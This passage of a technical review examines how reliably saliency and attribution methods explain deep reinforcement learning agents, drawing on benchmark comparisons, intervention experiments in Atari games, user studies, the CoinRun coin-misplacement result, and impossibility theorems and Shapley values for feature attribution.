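| Enduro | 32.9 / 41.2 | 37.6 / 39.1 | 36.3 / 38.0 | 34.6 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 33.4 |
| Seaquest | 6.4 / 34.3 | 8.1 / 29.0 | 14.3 / 21.4 | 14.4 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 8.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 17.0 / 62.8 | 26.2 / 45.7 | 32.7 / 37.7 | 39.1 / 14.2 | 18.8 / 15.6 |
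| VizDoom | 14.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 14.5 | 35.1 / 11.2 | 20.7 / 17.2 | 16.7 / 17.4 |
| Highway-env | 19.8 / 25.8 | 20.0 / 22.1 | 20.0 / 23.6 | 20.9 / 24.7 | 20.4 / 25.6 |

VisionMask had the best score in every comparison except deletion in Super Mario Bros, where RISE did slightly better. VisionMask's lead was large in Super Mario Bros and Ms. Pac-Man but very small in Highway-env. Highway-env has five actions, so an agent with no preference would give each a probability of 20%, and all the deletion scores there are within a percentage point of that. The paper reports no standard deviations and doesn't compare the maps with a random one.

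Zuo and colleagues were testing their own method, VisionMask, which learns to find pixels that preserve the agent's action when shown and remove its preference for that action when hidden. The insertion and deletion tests measure almost the same thing VisionMask is trained to do, while RISE, LIME, blur and SARFA receive no such training.

The choice of background may also have helped VisionMask. Zuo and colleagues chose a natural-looking background for each environment, such as an empty sea for Seaquest, and used it both to train VisionMask and to run the tests. They used published implementations of the other methods. If those kept their usual black or blurred replacements, the replacements didn't match the test background, and a mismatch of this kind lowered the scores of occlusion and SARFA in Huber, Limmer and André's benchmark. VisionMask's results also depended on the background. In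 Super Mario Bros, replacing the natural background with black lowered its insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8, which is better than RISE's.

A third measure, accuracy, is the share of test states in which the agent still chooses the same action after the program multiplies the screen by the saliency map and fills in the rest with background. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask scored 95.9%, RISE 80.5%, LIME 78.7%, and blur and SARFA 16.9% each. These scores are harder to interpret than the other two measures because they depend on the scale of the map as well as its ranking of the pixels. RISE's maps were almost flat, so multiplying the screen by them fades everything about equally and leaves the whole scene visible. A map with values near zero in most places hides most of the screen, even if it ranks the pixels correctly.

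Zuo and colleagues conclude from the flatness of RISE's maps that they contain little information. The flatness more likely comes from the constant offset in raw RISE scores, which rescaling removes without changing how the pixels rank. Insertion and deletion tests use only that ranking, so they are a fairer way to compare RISE with VisionMask.

Zuo and colleagues also removed highlighted objects from the screen in some examples. In one Super Mario Bros scene, removing a brick wall changed the agent's action, while removing the ground behind Mario did not. The second edit is a useful control because it shows that not every alteration changes the action. Zuo and colleagues describe the example states as random, but three or four per game are too few to show how often removing an object highlighted by VisionMask would change the action.

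VisionMask would need a different form of the parameter-randomisation check because, once trained, it computes its maps from the frame without using the agent. Scrambling the agent's weights would therefore leave the map for any given action unchanged. A researcher would instead have to train a new mask network for each scrambled agent and compare the resulting maps. Zuo and colleagues report that ten rounds of training took about 0.7 hours in Super Mario Bros, so this would be practical for a few layers.

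## What people conclude from the explanations, and whether it is true

When a saliency map of a Breakout frame shows a bright patch over a gap in the brick wall, the patch means only that altering those pixels changes an output of the network. A viewer who concludes that the agent is aiming at the gap is also assuming that the network recognises the gap as a tunnel and that the agent moves its paddle to send the ball there.

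*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, examines how often researchers draw such conclusions without checking them. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour and made 46 claims in total. Every claim treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. A single paper made 17 of the 46 claims, which skews these figures. Counted by paper, 2 of the 11 tested a claim, a higher share but still low.

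Researchers have tested some of these claims with simple checks. Saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to its usual path. The agent carried on without eating it. Another agent seemed to favour shooting from the left in Space Invaders. When the researchers turned the formation of enemy ships upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In Seaquest, visualisations suggested that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low, and further games showed that it died mostly of suffocation.

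Other claims are harder to check, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show this to be false. But a narrower version could be tested. If the agent mistakes divers for enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should hardly change its Q-values.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

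Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For example, a claim about Breakout might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it hitting the ball towards that tunnel.

To test a claim, they change the game's state and let the game draw the new picture. The state is the set of facts behind the screen, such as the position of the ball and which bricks remain. Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games for research, lets an investigator set these facts directly. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* distinguishes three types of change:

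| Type of change | Alters the pixels | Alters the game state | Alters the concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

The masks and blurs behind most saliency maps distort the picture so that it no longer matches the game, as did the painted-out bricks in Helmboldt's test. When the simulator removes a brick, every later frame matches the game, so the investigator can let the agent play on and measure its behaviour over many moves. A claim about aiming requires such measurements.

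Testing an explanation by changing the game's state requires a version of the game that the investigator can edit, and someone has to build that version first. Atrey and colleagues note that investigators can also make some changes, such as shifting the bricks, by editing pixels, though this is more tedious. They also warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents with a memory.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

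Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object-based saliency maps. In Breakout, they shifted the brick wall sideways. An agent with a general idea of a tunnel should respond to it similarly wherever it is, so the tunnel should stay about equally bright on the map. But the tunnel became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right.

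The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. The researchers moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the pattern still did not carry over. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored map either. The researchers concluded that the tunnel's brightness depends heavily on its location, and that the claim about aiming does not hold for all tunnels.

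This experiment compares maps and does not measure where the agent sends the ball. An agent that always digs on the left, like the one Zahavy and colleagues studied, would probably learn little about tunnels on the right, but it could still aim at the tunnels it normally makes. To test this narrower claim, one could start many games with a tunnel on the usual side and many with the same tunnel mirrored on the other side, and count how often the ball goes through each.

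### A false score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the agent might be using the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same move could always be right at a given score.

They changed the displayed score in four ways:

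- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Each version ran for 1,000 time steps, and the researchers averaged 50 samples. All four changes altered the reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early. The agent played worse in the two versions where the score jumped about. But the score stayed about as bright on the maps as in normal play.

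A likely reason is that an object-based map measures how much the output changes when the score disappears, not how the agent responds to different scores. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, since false scores made the agent play differently, but it could not show which false scores would harm its play the most.

The researchers also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For object-based maps, the four correlations were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 7.5% of the variation. Only one was statistically significant according to the paper's main text, but the appendix lists very small p-values for three. These p-values are probably too small, because they appear to have been calculated as if the 1,000 time steps were independent, although neighbouring steps are similar.

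### Near and distant enemies

Enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the Amidar maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the correlation again. If the claim is right, the correlations should be clearly negative.

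| Enemy | Object-based map, normal play | Object-based map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(For enemy 2 on the object-based map in normal play, the paper prints −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 only fits −0.030.)

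Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are not correlated, and that people had seen a pattern that wasn't there. This is too strong for the blur maps, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer. But most of that relationship vanished when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. This intervention was needed to show that something else that tends to happen when enemies are close may have caused the relationship.

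However, the intervention had fewer samples. Judging by the p-values, some enemies had about 130, which is too few to rule out a correlation of −0.2. The experiment is good evidence against a strong effect of distance, but there could still be a weak one.

### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Researchers can use a map to find ideas to test, but they need other evidence to support an explanation.

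The best defence of saliency maps is that these experiments mainly tested the conclusions people drew from them. The Breakout experiment rests on the assumption that an agent that has learned about tunnels will respond the same way to equivalent scenes, but neural networks often don't. If this agent treats left and right tunnels differently, a map that changes when the scene is mirrored is accurate. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score, and few people would have suspected from watching the agent play that the score might matter to it.

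Other researchers blame the way people use saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* aims to make the use of saliency systematic by replacing the inspection of a few frames with quantitative analysis. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful In Deep Reinforcement Learning?* reports that gradient-based maps can show when an agent earns its rewards by memorising a policy instead of responding to the game.

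These replies support using maps to find out which pixels an agent depends on, but not concluding that "the agent aims at the tunnel". Even averaging a thousand maps doesn't show what the agent does with the bright region. Testing that requires changing the tunnel and watching where the ball goes.

### Students and planted hints

Researchers who work with agents every day can draw the wrong conclusion from a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents from their hint-pixel experiment, one that relied on the hints and a control agent. The students watched videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps, and answered questions each time.

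| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent without useful hints (correct) | 11 students | 18 students |
| The agent that relies on hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The maps seem to have helped. Of the 26 students who named an agent after seeing them, 18 were right and eight still preferred the agent that relied on hints. If all 26 had guessed, 18 or more would have been right about 4% of the time. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers simply because they had a second look.

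Students also answered a second question, about what information each agent mainly used. With the maps, 21 of the 31 students correctly named the hint pixels for the agent that relied on them. This is close to reading the answer off the picture, since the hints sat in a fixed place and lit up. A harder test would be to tell students that the hints were about to disappear and ask them which agent's score would collapse.

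### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, by Andrew Anderson and colleagues, tested both kinds of understanding. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack an object in one of four quarters of the map. They divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, or both.

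For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. Because participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation of that decision, the predictions measured whether they could apply what they had learned to a new situation.

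People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Comparing everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not also showed a benefit (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

People also noticed different things depending on which explanations they saw. Only people who saw the reward bars noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. These predictions were errors left over from random moves during training. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

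No group was consistently the most accurate at predicting what the agent would do, and nobody's accuracy improved over the session. At two points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group was right more than 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. At three other points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time more often, 17 times compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some of them tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer.

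The experiment therefore found better descriptions but not better predictions. It used saliency maps of object properties in a specially built game, so maps of Atari pixels might have different effects. But *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* also tested predictions and found no clear advantage for saliency maps either, according to Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They report that maps helped people predict the output of image classifiers in two other studies, though people were still right only about 60% of the time.

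### Adding saliency maps to selected moments of play

Huber and colleagues compared the effect of choosing which moments of play people see with the effect of adding saliency maps to those moments. They recruited 133 people online and showed them short videos of three Pac-Man agents. The first agent had learned from the normal rewards, the second only from rewards for eating power pills, and the third from the normal rewards plus a penalty for getting caught by a ghost.

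Half the participants saw moments drawn at random from the agents' games. The others saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that favours states where the best action's Q-value is far above the second-best action's and avoids states that look alike. Within each half, some also saw saliency maps made with a version of LRP.

Participants named the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents should play for them. The researchers had written down the correct answers in advance, based on how they had trained the agents.

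| Task | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Selected moments | Selected moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better agent | 54% correct | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Naming the important objects (score) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Without maps, selecting the moments clearly helped with both tasks. Adding maps to selected moments made almost no difference. With random moments, the maps may have helped people choose the better agent (p = 0.062), but they lowered the score for naming objects. The researchers tested only whether maps improved this score, and got p = 0.965. A test for harm would give about 0.035, so the maps may have misled people, although one result among several comparisons is weak evidence.

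The results for written descriptions were more encouraging. Among people shown selected moments, those who also saw maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better (p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Anderson and colleagues also found that maps helped slightly with descriptions.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its saliency was spread over many areas, which they took as a sign that it was considering more information. In fact, that agent had not yet learned what was important. People can misread a map this way even if it is perfectly faithful.

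The answers treated as correct are also open to doubt. An agent trained to eat power pills may not rely on the pills' pixels in the way a person would expect. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet know an agent's true reasoning for this task, and that their maps did not help people identify the agents' different goals.

### Feeling helped and being right

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine game states, each with the agent's action and a VisionMask saliency map, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. The researchers report that over 89% found the maps helpful.

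The abstract makes a stronger claim, that VisionMask "significantly improves human understanding of agent behavior". The survey doesn't establish this, because it records people's opinions of their own understanding. A map that highlights a nearby enemy would seem helpful even if the agent had ignored the enemy. Showing some participants maps from another state, without telling them, would reveal how much their approval depends on the maps being right. Asking everyone to predict the agent's next move would test understanding more directly.

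Several studies include questions of this kind, though for other types of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and measured satisfaction and trust separately from whether people recognised the cause of an agent's failure. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to rank explanations by helpfulness in some tasks, and in others to predict the agent's next move before and after seeing an explanation. *xSRL* (2024) asked participants what an agent would do in risky states and whether it would reach its goal safely.

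*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses a design that would suit saliency maps especially well. The researchers combined two driving policies in one agent, which switched from normal driving to another behaviour when a particular event occurred, and asked participants to identify the event. The researchers knew the right answer because they had programmed it, as with the hint pixels, but participants could not identify it from a single frame.

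None of the studies described here gave participants a t-SNE map. Greydanus and colleagues argue that such maps are hard for non-experts to interpret because they require an understanding of embeddings, but they did not test this. Researchers could test it by showing people a map of an agent's game states, giving them a new screen, and asking what the agent will do next. Giving a second group the same screenshots in a plain grid would show whether the arrangement of the points adds anything to the pictures.

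### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. Researchers trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to aim for the end of the level instead of the coin, and in training the two were always in the same place.

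Researchers made attribution maps for one CoinRun agent on ordinary levels. The maps showed that the coin raised the agent's estimate of future reward, so a viewer could reasonably have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the coin. When other researchers later moved the coin, the same agent ran past it.

The original maps may still have been faithful. On ordinary levels, a visible coin means that the reward is near, so the value estimate should reasonably depend on it. But these are actor-critic agents, which do not use the value estimate to choose their moves. On levels where the coin had been moved, it generally no longer raised the value estimate of a similar agent. In one recorded run, that estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right.

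A saliency map of the actor would have been more relevant. If blacking out the coin left the agent's choice of moves unchanged, an investigator might have wondered whether it was pursuing the coin. But the test would have been inconclusive, because every coin in training had been on the right, so an agent that did pursue coins would also run right when it could not see one.

| Situation | Agent that pursues the coin | Agent that heads for the end |
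|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | Runs right | Runs right |
| Coin blacked out | Runs right | Runs right |
| Coin moved to a side passage | Turns off to get the coin | Runs right |

A t-SNE map of ordinary levels has the same problem. It might show a cluster of states just before the reward, but "near the coin" and "near the end" would describe that cluster equally well.

The researchers also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. The larger the share of random-coin levels, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. An investigator could use these agents to check explanation methods. Using only ordinary levels, the investigator would make saliency maps for an agent that pursues the coin and one that doesn't, then ask people to tell the agents apart from the maps. If people could not, the maps would have given no warning in the original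 case.

Showing people more of the agent's normal play would not help much. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested how well people could judge an agent's performance in an unfamiliar environment. Some participants saw random or important moments from the agent's usual environment, and others saw it act in a more diverse set of states. The researchers expected only the diverse states to be informative. In CoinRun, a hundred videos of ordinary levels would all show the agent reaching the coin, but a single video of a level with the coin in a side passage could show the agent running past it.

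## What attribution cannot establish in principle

Some faults of saliency maps come from too few masks, an unsuitable replacement colour or careless reading, and better practice reduces them. Others remain even when every score is exact, because a map condenses an agent's responses to a huge number of altered frames into one number per region, and it describes only one output at one moment.

### Scores that add up but do not predict

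Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that are often taken as signs of reliability. Let f be the model, x its input and φⱼ the score of feature j. Completeness means that the scores account for the whole difference between the output and its average over a baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

X is a random input drawn from the baseline, which may be the training data or a single black image. Linearity concerns models whose features do not interact. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature j must get the score it would get from fⱼ alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

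Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls when feature j increases slightly, and decides from the scores alone. The specificity of their decision rule is the lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model whose output does rise. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the method is complete and linear, every such rule satisfies

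specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The same bound holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays the same". The proof assumes that the models can include piecewise linear functions, as common neural networks can, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.

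An example with one feature shows why the scores fail. The feature is the ball's distance to the right of the paddle, with a current value of 5 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(5) − f(0). The outputs of the four invented agents below are linear between the points shown.

| Agent | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Score | Effect of moving the ball right from 5 |
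|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Output rises |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 get the same score but respond differently when the ball moves. Agents 1 and 4 respond identically when the ball is between 4 and 6 but get different scores. The score depends on the agent's output at 0, which can take any value without affecting the agent's response near 5. Linearity extends this argument to models with many features.

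The theorem concerns the worst case, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so the results do not carry over directly to RISE's larger cells.

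Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can change no faster than the input, about 20,000 queries are enough to answer this with perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. Two or three RISE maps with 8,000 masks each use about as many queries. However, the number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features.

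### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for RISE

RISE is linear in the model's output, meaning that the map of a sum of two outputs is the sum of their maps. This is why subtracting one action's map from another's works. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" in a different sense, and raw RISE scores have neither of their two properties. In the earlier example with Q(left) = 10s + 2b, the ball contributes 2 by itself but scores 7. The three cells' scores add to 24, but the Q-value falls by only 12 when the whole screen turns black.

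The visible-minus-hidden difference comes closer, giving the ball 2, the score display 10 and the irrelevant cell 0, which add up to 12. But when features interact, the differences can add up to the wrong total. If an agent outputs 1 only when it can see all three cells, each cell's difference at p = 0.5 is 0.25, and the total is 0.75 instead of 1. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover this score either.

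Its proof, however, uses only models whose features do not interact, and for those models the difference is complete and linear. If hiding the ball's distance means setting it to 0, the difference is 1 for agents 1, 2 and 3. The same counterexamples therefore apply to this version of RISE.

When the input is pixels, RISE's masks can dim or remove the ball but cannot move it. Two agents that respond identically to every masked frame get identical maps, even if one would follow the ball when it moved left and the other would ignore it. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among methods that have worked better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks, but note that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

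RISE can also fail to show what happens when regions are hidden, even though its masks test this. The "a or b" and "a and b" agents have the same rescaled map. Changing the visibility probability p separates these two agents, but it does not separate every pair. Suppose a screen has four cells, a, b, c and d. One agent's output is 1 point if a and b are both visible, plus 1 point if c and d are both visible. A second agent follows the same rule but pairs a with c and b with d. For any p, every cell's visible-minus-hidden difference is p for both agents, and their raw RISE scores are also identical. Yet hiding a and b together lowers the first agent's output from 2 to 1 and the second agent's from 2 to 0.

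Using more masks would not fix this, because the scores in the example are already exact. Scoring pairs of cells would fix it, but a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and some agents might depend on groups of three or more cells.

### RISE, Banzhaf values and Shapley values

Game theorists have long studied how to divide credit among players who act together. If each cell of the screen is a player, the network's output with only the cells in S visible is the result f(S) that those players achieve. The Banzhaf value of cell i is its average effect over all subsets S of the other cells:

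Banzhaf(i) = (1/2ᵈ⁻¹) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where d is the number of cells. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, set out the weights that several methods give to each subset. RISE gives 1/2ᵈ⁻¹ to every subset that includes the cell and 0 to the rest. The Banzhaf value gives the same weights to the subsets that include the cell and −1/2ᵈ⁻¹ to those that do not. It therefore equals the visible-minus-hidden difference when each cell is independently visible with probability 0.5. The equality holds for the grid cells before RISE enlarges and shifts the mask, since neighbouring pixels in the finished mask are not independent.

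The Shapley value averages the same effects with different weights:

Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

These weights give each subset size the same total weight. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3 despite the difference in seats. The Banzhaf value is 1/2 for each, because a party's votes decide the result in two of the four possible combinations of the other parties. The Shapley values add up to 1, the value of passing the law, while the Banzhaf values add up to 1.5.

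On a 7 by 7 grid where RISE leaves each cell visible with probability p = 0.5, about 97% of masks show between 17 and 31 of the other 48 cells. The Shapley value puts only 31% of its weight on that range and the rest on frames closer to fully black or fully visible. Averaging the visible-minus-hidden difference evenly over every p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. That difference is 1 − p for the "or" agent and p for the "and" agent, so the Shapley value is 0.5 for both.

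Shapley values therefore do not distinguish those two agents, or the two agents with four cells. They do support statements about shares, such as "the ball accounts for a third of the change in the Q-value", which RISE scores do not. But such statements depend on completeness, which is also one of the properties that make the impossibility theorem apply to a method.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

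Explaining an agent also requires choosing f, because explaining a Q-value can give a different answer from explaining the reward the agent actually collects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this with an agent on a small grid. The agent knows its coordinates x and y. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The best move is always north, which gives a return of 8 from either square in the bottom row and 9 from either square in the row above.

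Suppose the agent is in the bottom row. If both coordinates are hidden, it could be in any of the four squares, so the average prediction is 8.5. Revealing y lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not x is known, so the Shapley value of y for the prediction is −0.5. But the agent goes north whatever it can see. Hiding y would change neither its move nor its return, so the score of y is 0 for both behaviour and outcome.

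A square can also matter to the outcome without affecting the agent's predicted return. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position, and every square's score for the prediction is zero too. But when the agent has to block a winning line, the opponent's two marks get the highest scores for the outcome, because the agent might lose if it could not see them.

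The later framework by Beechey and colleagues calculates all three kinds of score for the car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. A wrong turn at the second sign takes the car off the map. Direction and distance get equal scores, so the table shows one number for each case.

| Junction | Score for the probability of the chosen turn | Score for the actual return | Score for the predicted return |
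|---|---|---|---|
| First (turns right) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second (turns left) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, the return is 9 after the correct turn and −1 after the wrong one. A car that could read neither feature would turn each way half the time and average 4. Reading the sign therefore adds 5 points, which the two features share. At the first junction, reading the sign adds nothing because both routes are equally long.

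To explain an outcome, rather than a prediction or a choice, the investigator has to let the game continue. Beechey and colleagues hide features only in the state under study and let the agent follow its normal policy everywhere else. Helmboldt's deletion test also measured outcomes, but it removed pixels at every decision, so its scores reflect the combined effect of all those changes. Neither measurement shows that an agent follows a plan, such as digging a tunnel, over a long series of moves.

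Computing these scores exactly is practical only for small problems. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so explaining the outcome in every state would mean estimating returns for about 11.5 billion combinations of state and subset. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proposes training one network to estimate all these returns, with the state and the visible features as extra inputs. Other networks learn how the agent would act with features hidden, and predict the Shapley values directly. This avoids separate calculations for each state, but the explanations then depend on the networks' accuracy.

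### Credit for information the agent ignores

In the road-sign table, distance gets as much credit as direction, although the car follows only the arrows. This is because the method fills in hidden features from states the agent visits. The car sees "10 miles" only at the first junction, so an observer can predict the right turn from the distance alone. The score reflects the information in the feature, whether or not the policy uses it.

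Replacing the hidden direction with one drawn independently of the distance would give distance a score of zero, but it would also create signs that never occur, such as one that points right and gives 2 miles. Blacking out pixels in an Atari frame also creates inputs that never occur. Lin and colleagues show that two models that agree on every realistic input can get different attributions if the method fills in fixed values, but not if it averages over realistic replacements. Two agents that play identically could therefore have different RISE maps. An investigator has to decide whether the explanation should describe the network's response to artificial frames or the information available in real ones.

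Correlated features also make rankings unstable between agents. If the score display and the remaining bricks both show how far a Breakout game has progressed, one agent may learn to use the display and another the bricks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under such conditions, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. This matters for claims about what a training method generally produces, but less for explaining one trained agent, since a faithful ranking should differ if the agents do.

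### Averaging explanations over many states

Beechey and colleagues prove that their behaviour scores, averaged over all the states an agent visits, are always zero for every feature and every action, so this average cannot describe the agent's whole policy. Each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and those departures cancel. In the road-sign example, direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

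The same holds for predictions, whose scores of −0.25 and 0.25 also cancel. Outcome scores can have a nonzero average. At the two junctions they are 0 and 2.5, which average 1.25, but Beechey and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an average is useful. Their proof does not cover RISE, because RISE compares visible regions with black ones instead of with the agent's average behaviour. Averaging over a chosen set of states, such as those just before the ball reaches the paddle, could also give a nonzero result.

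Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. One possible explanation is that seeing these squares as unopened made the agent more likely to open them. The outcome scores alone could not establish this, so the researchers calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square, and the results supported the explanation.

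### What access to the network adds

An investigator with access to the weights can calculate gradients. In the ball-distance example, the gradient at 5 is 1 for agent 1, −1 for agent 2 and 0 for agent 3, so it distinguishes agents that the complete and linear scores could not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably show whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change. But when a ball moves on an Atari screen, some pixels go from bright to black and others from black to bright, which is not a small change to the input.

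An accurate probe shows that a network's hidden activations contain certain information, but the policy may not use it, as with the divers in the Seaquest agent's t-SNE clusters. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) studies language models trained on chess and Othello games, and notes that linear probes accurately classified various properties of the board from their activations. Researchers can also apply probes to reinforcement learning agents.

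A probe can find only concepts that the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders try to find concepts without such a list. They approximate an activation vector h as a combination of learned directions dᵢ:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector. The coefficients zᵢ cannot be negative, and training keeps most of them at or near zero, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable feature. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to agents for the Game of Hidden Rules. It trains the autoencoder to minimise

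‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

The first term penalises errors in ĥ, the reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalises large coefficients. In the third, ℓ contains the agent's action logits and ℓ̂ is a prediction of them from z. This term, with α = 0.1, encourages the autoencoder to keep information related to the agent's behaviour. However, the agent does not use the newly added part that predicts the logits, so a feature can help predict a move without contributing to the agent's own calculation of it. To test for a contribution, a researcher would change the feature, put the reconstructed activations back into the agent and see whether it acts differently.

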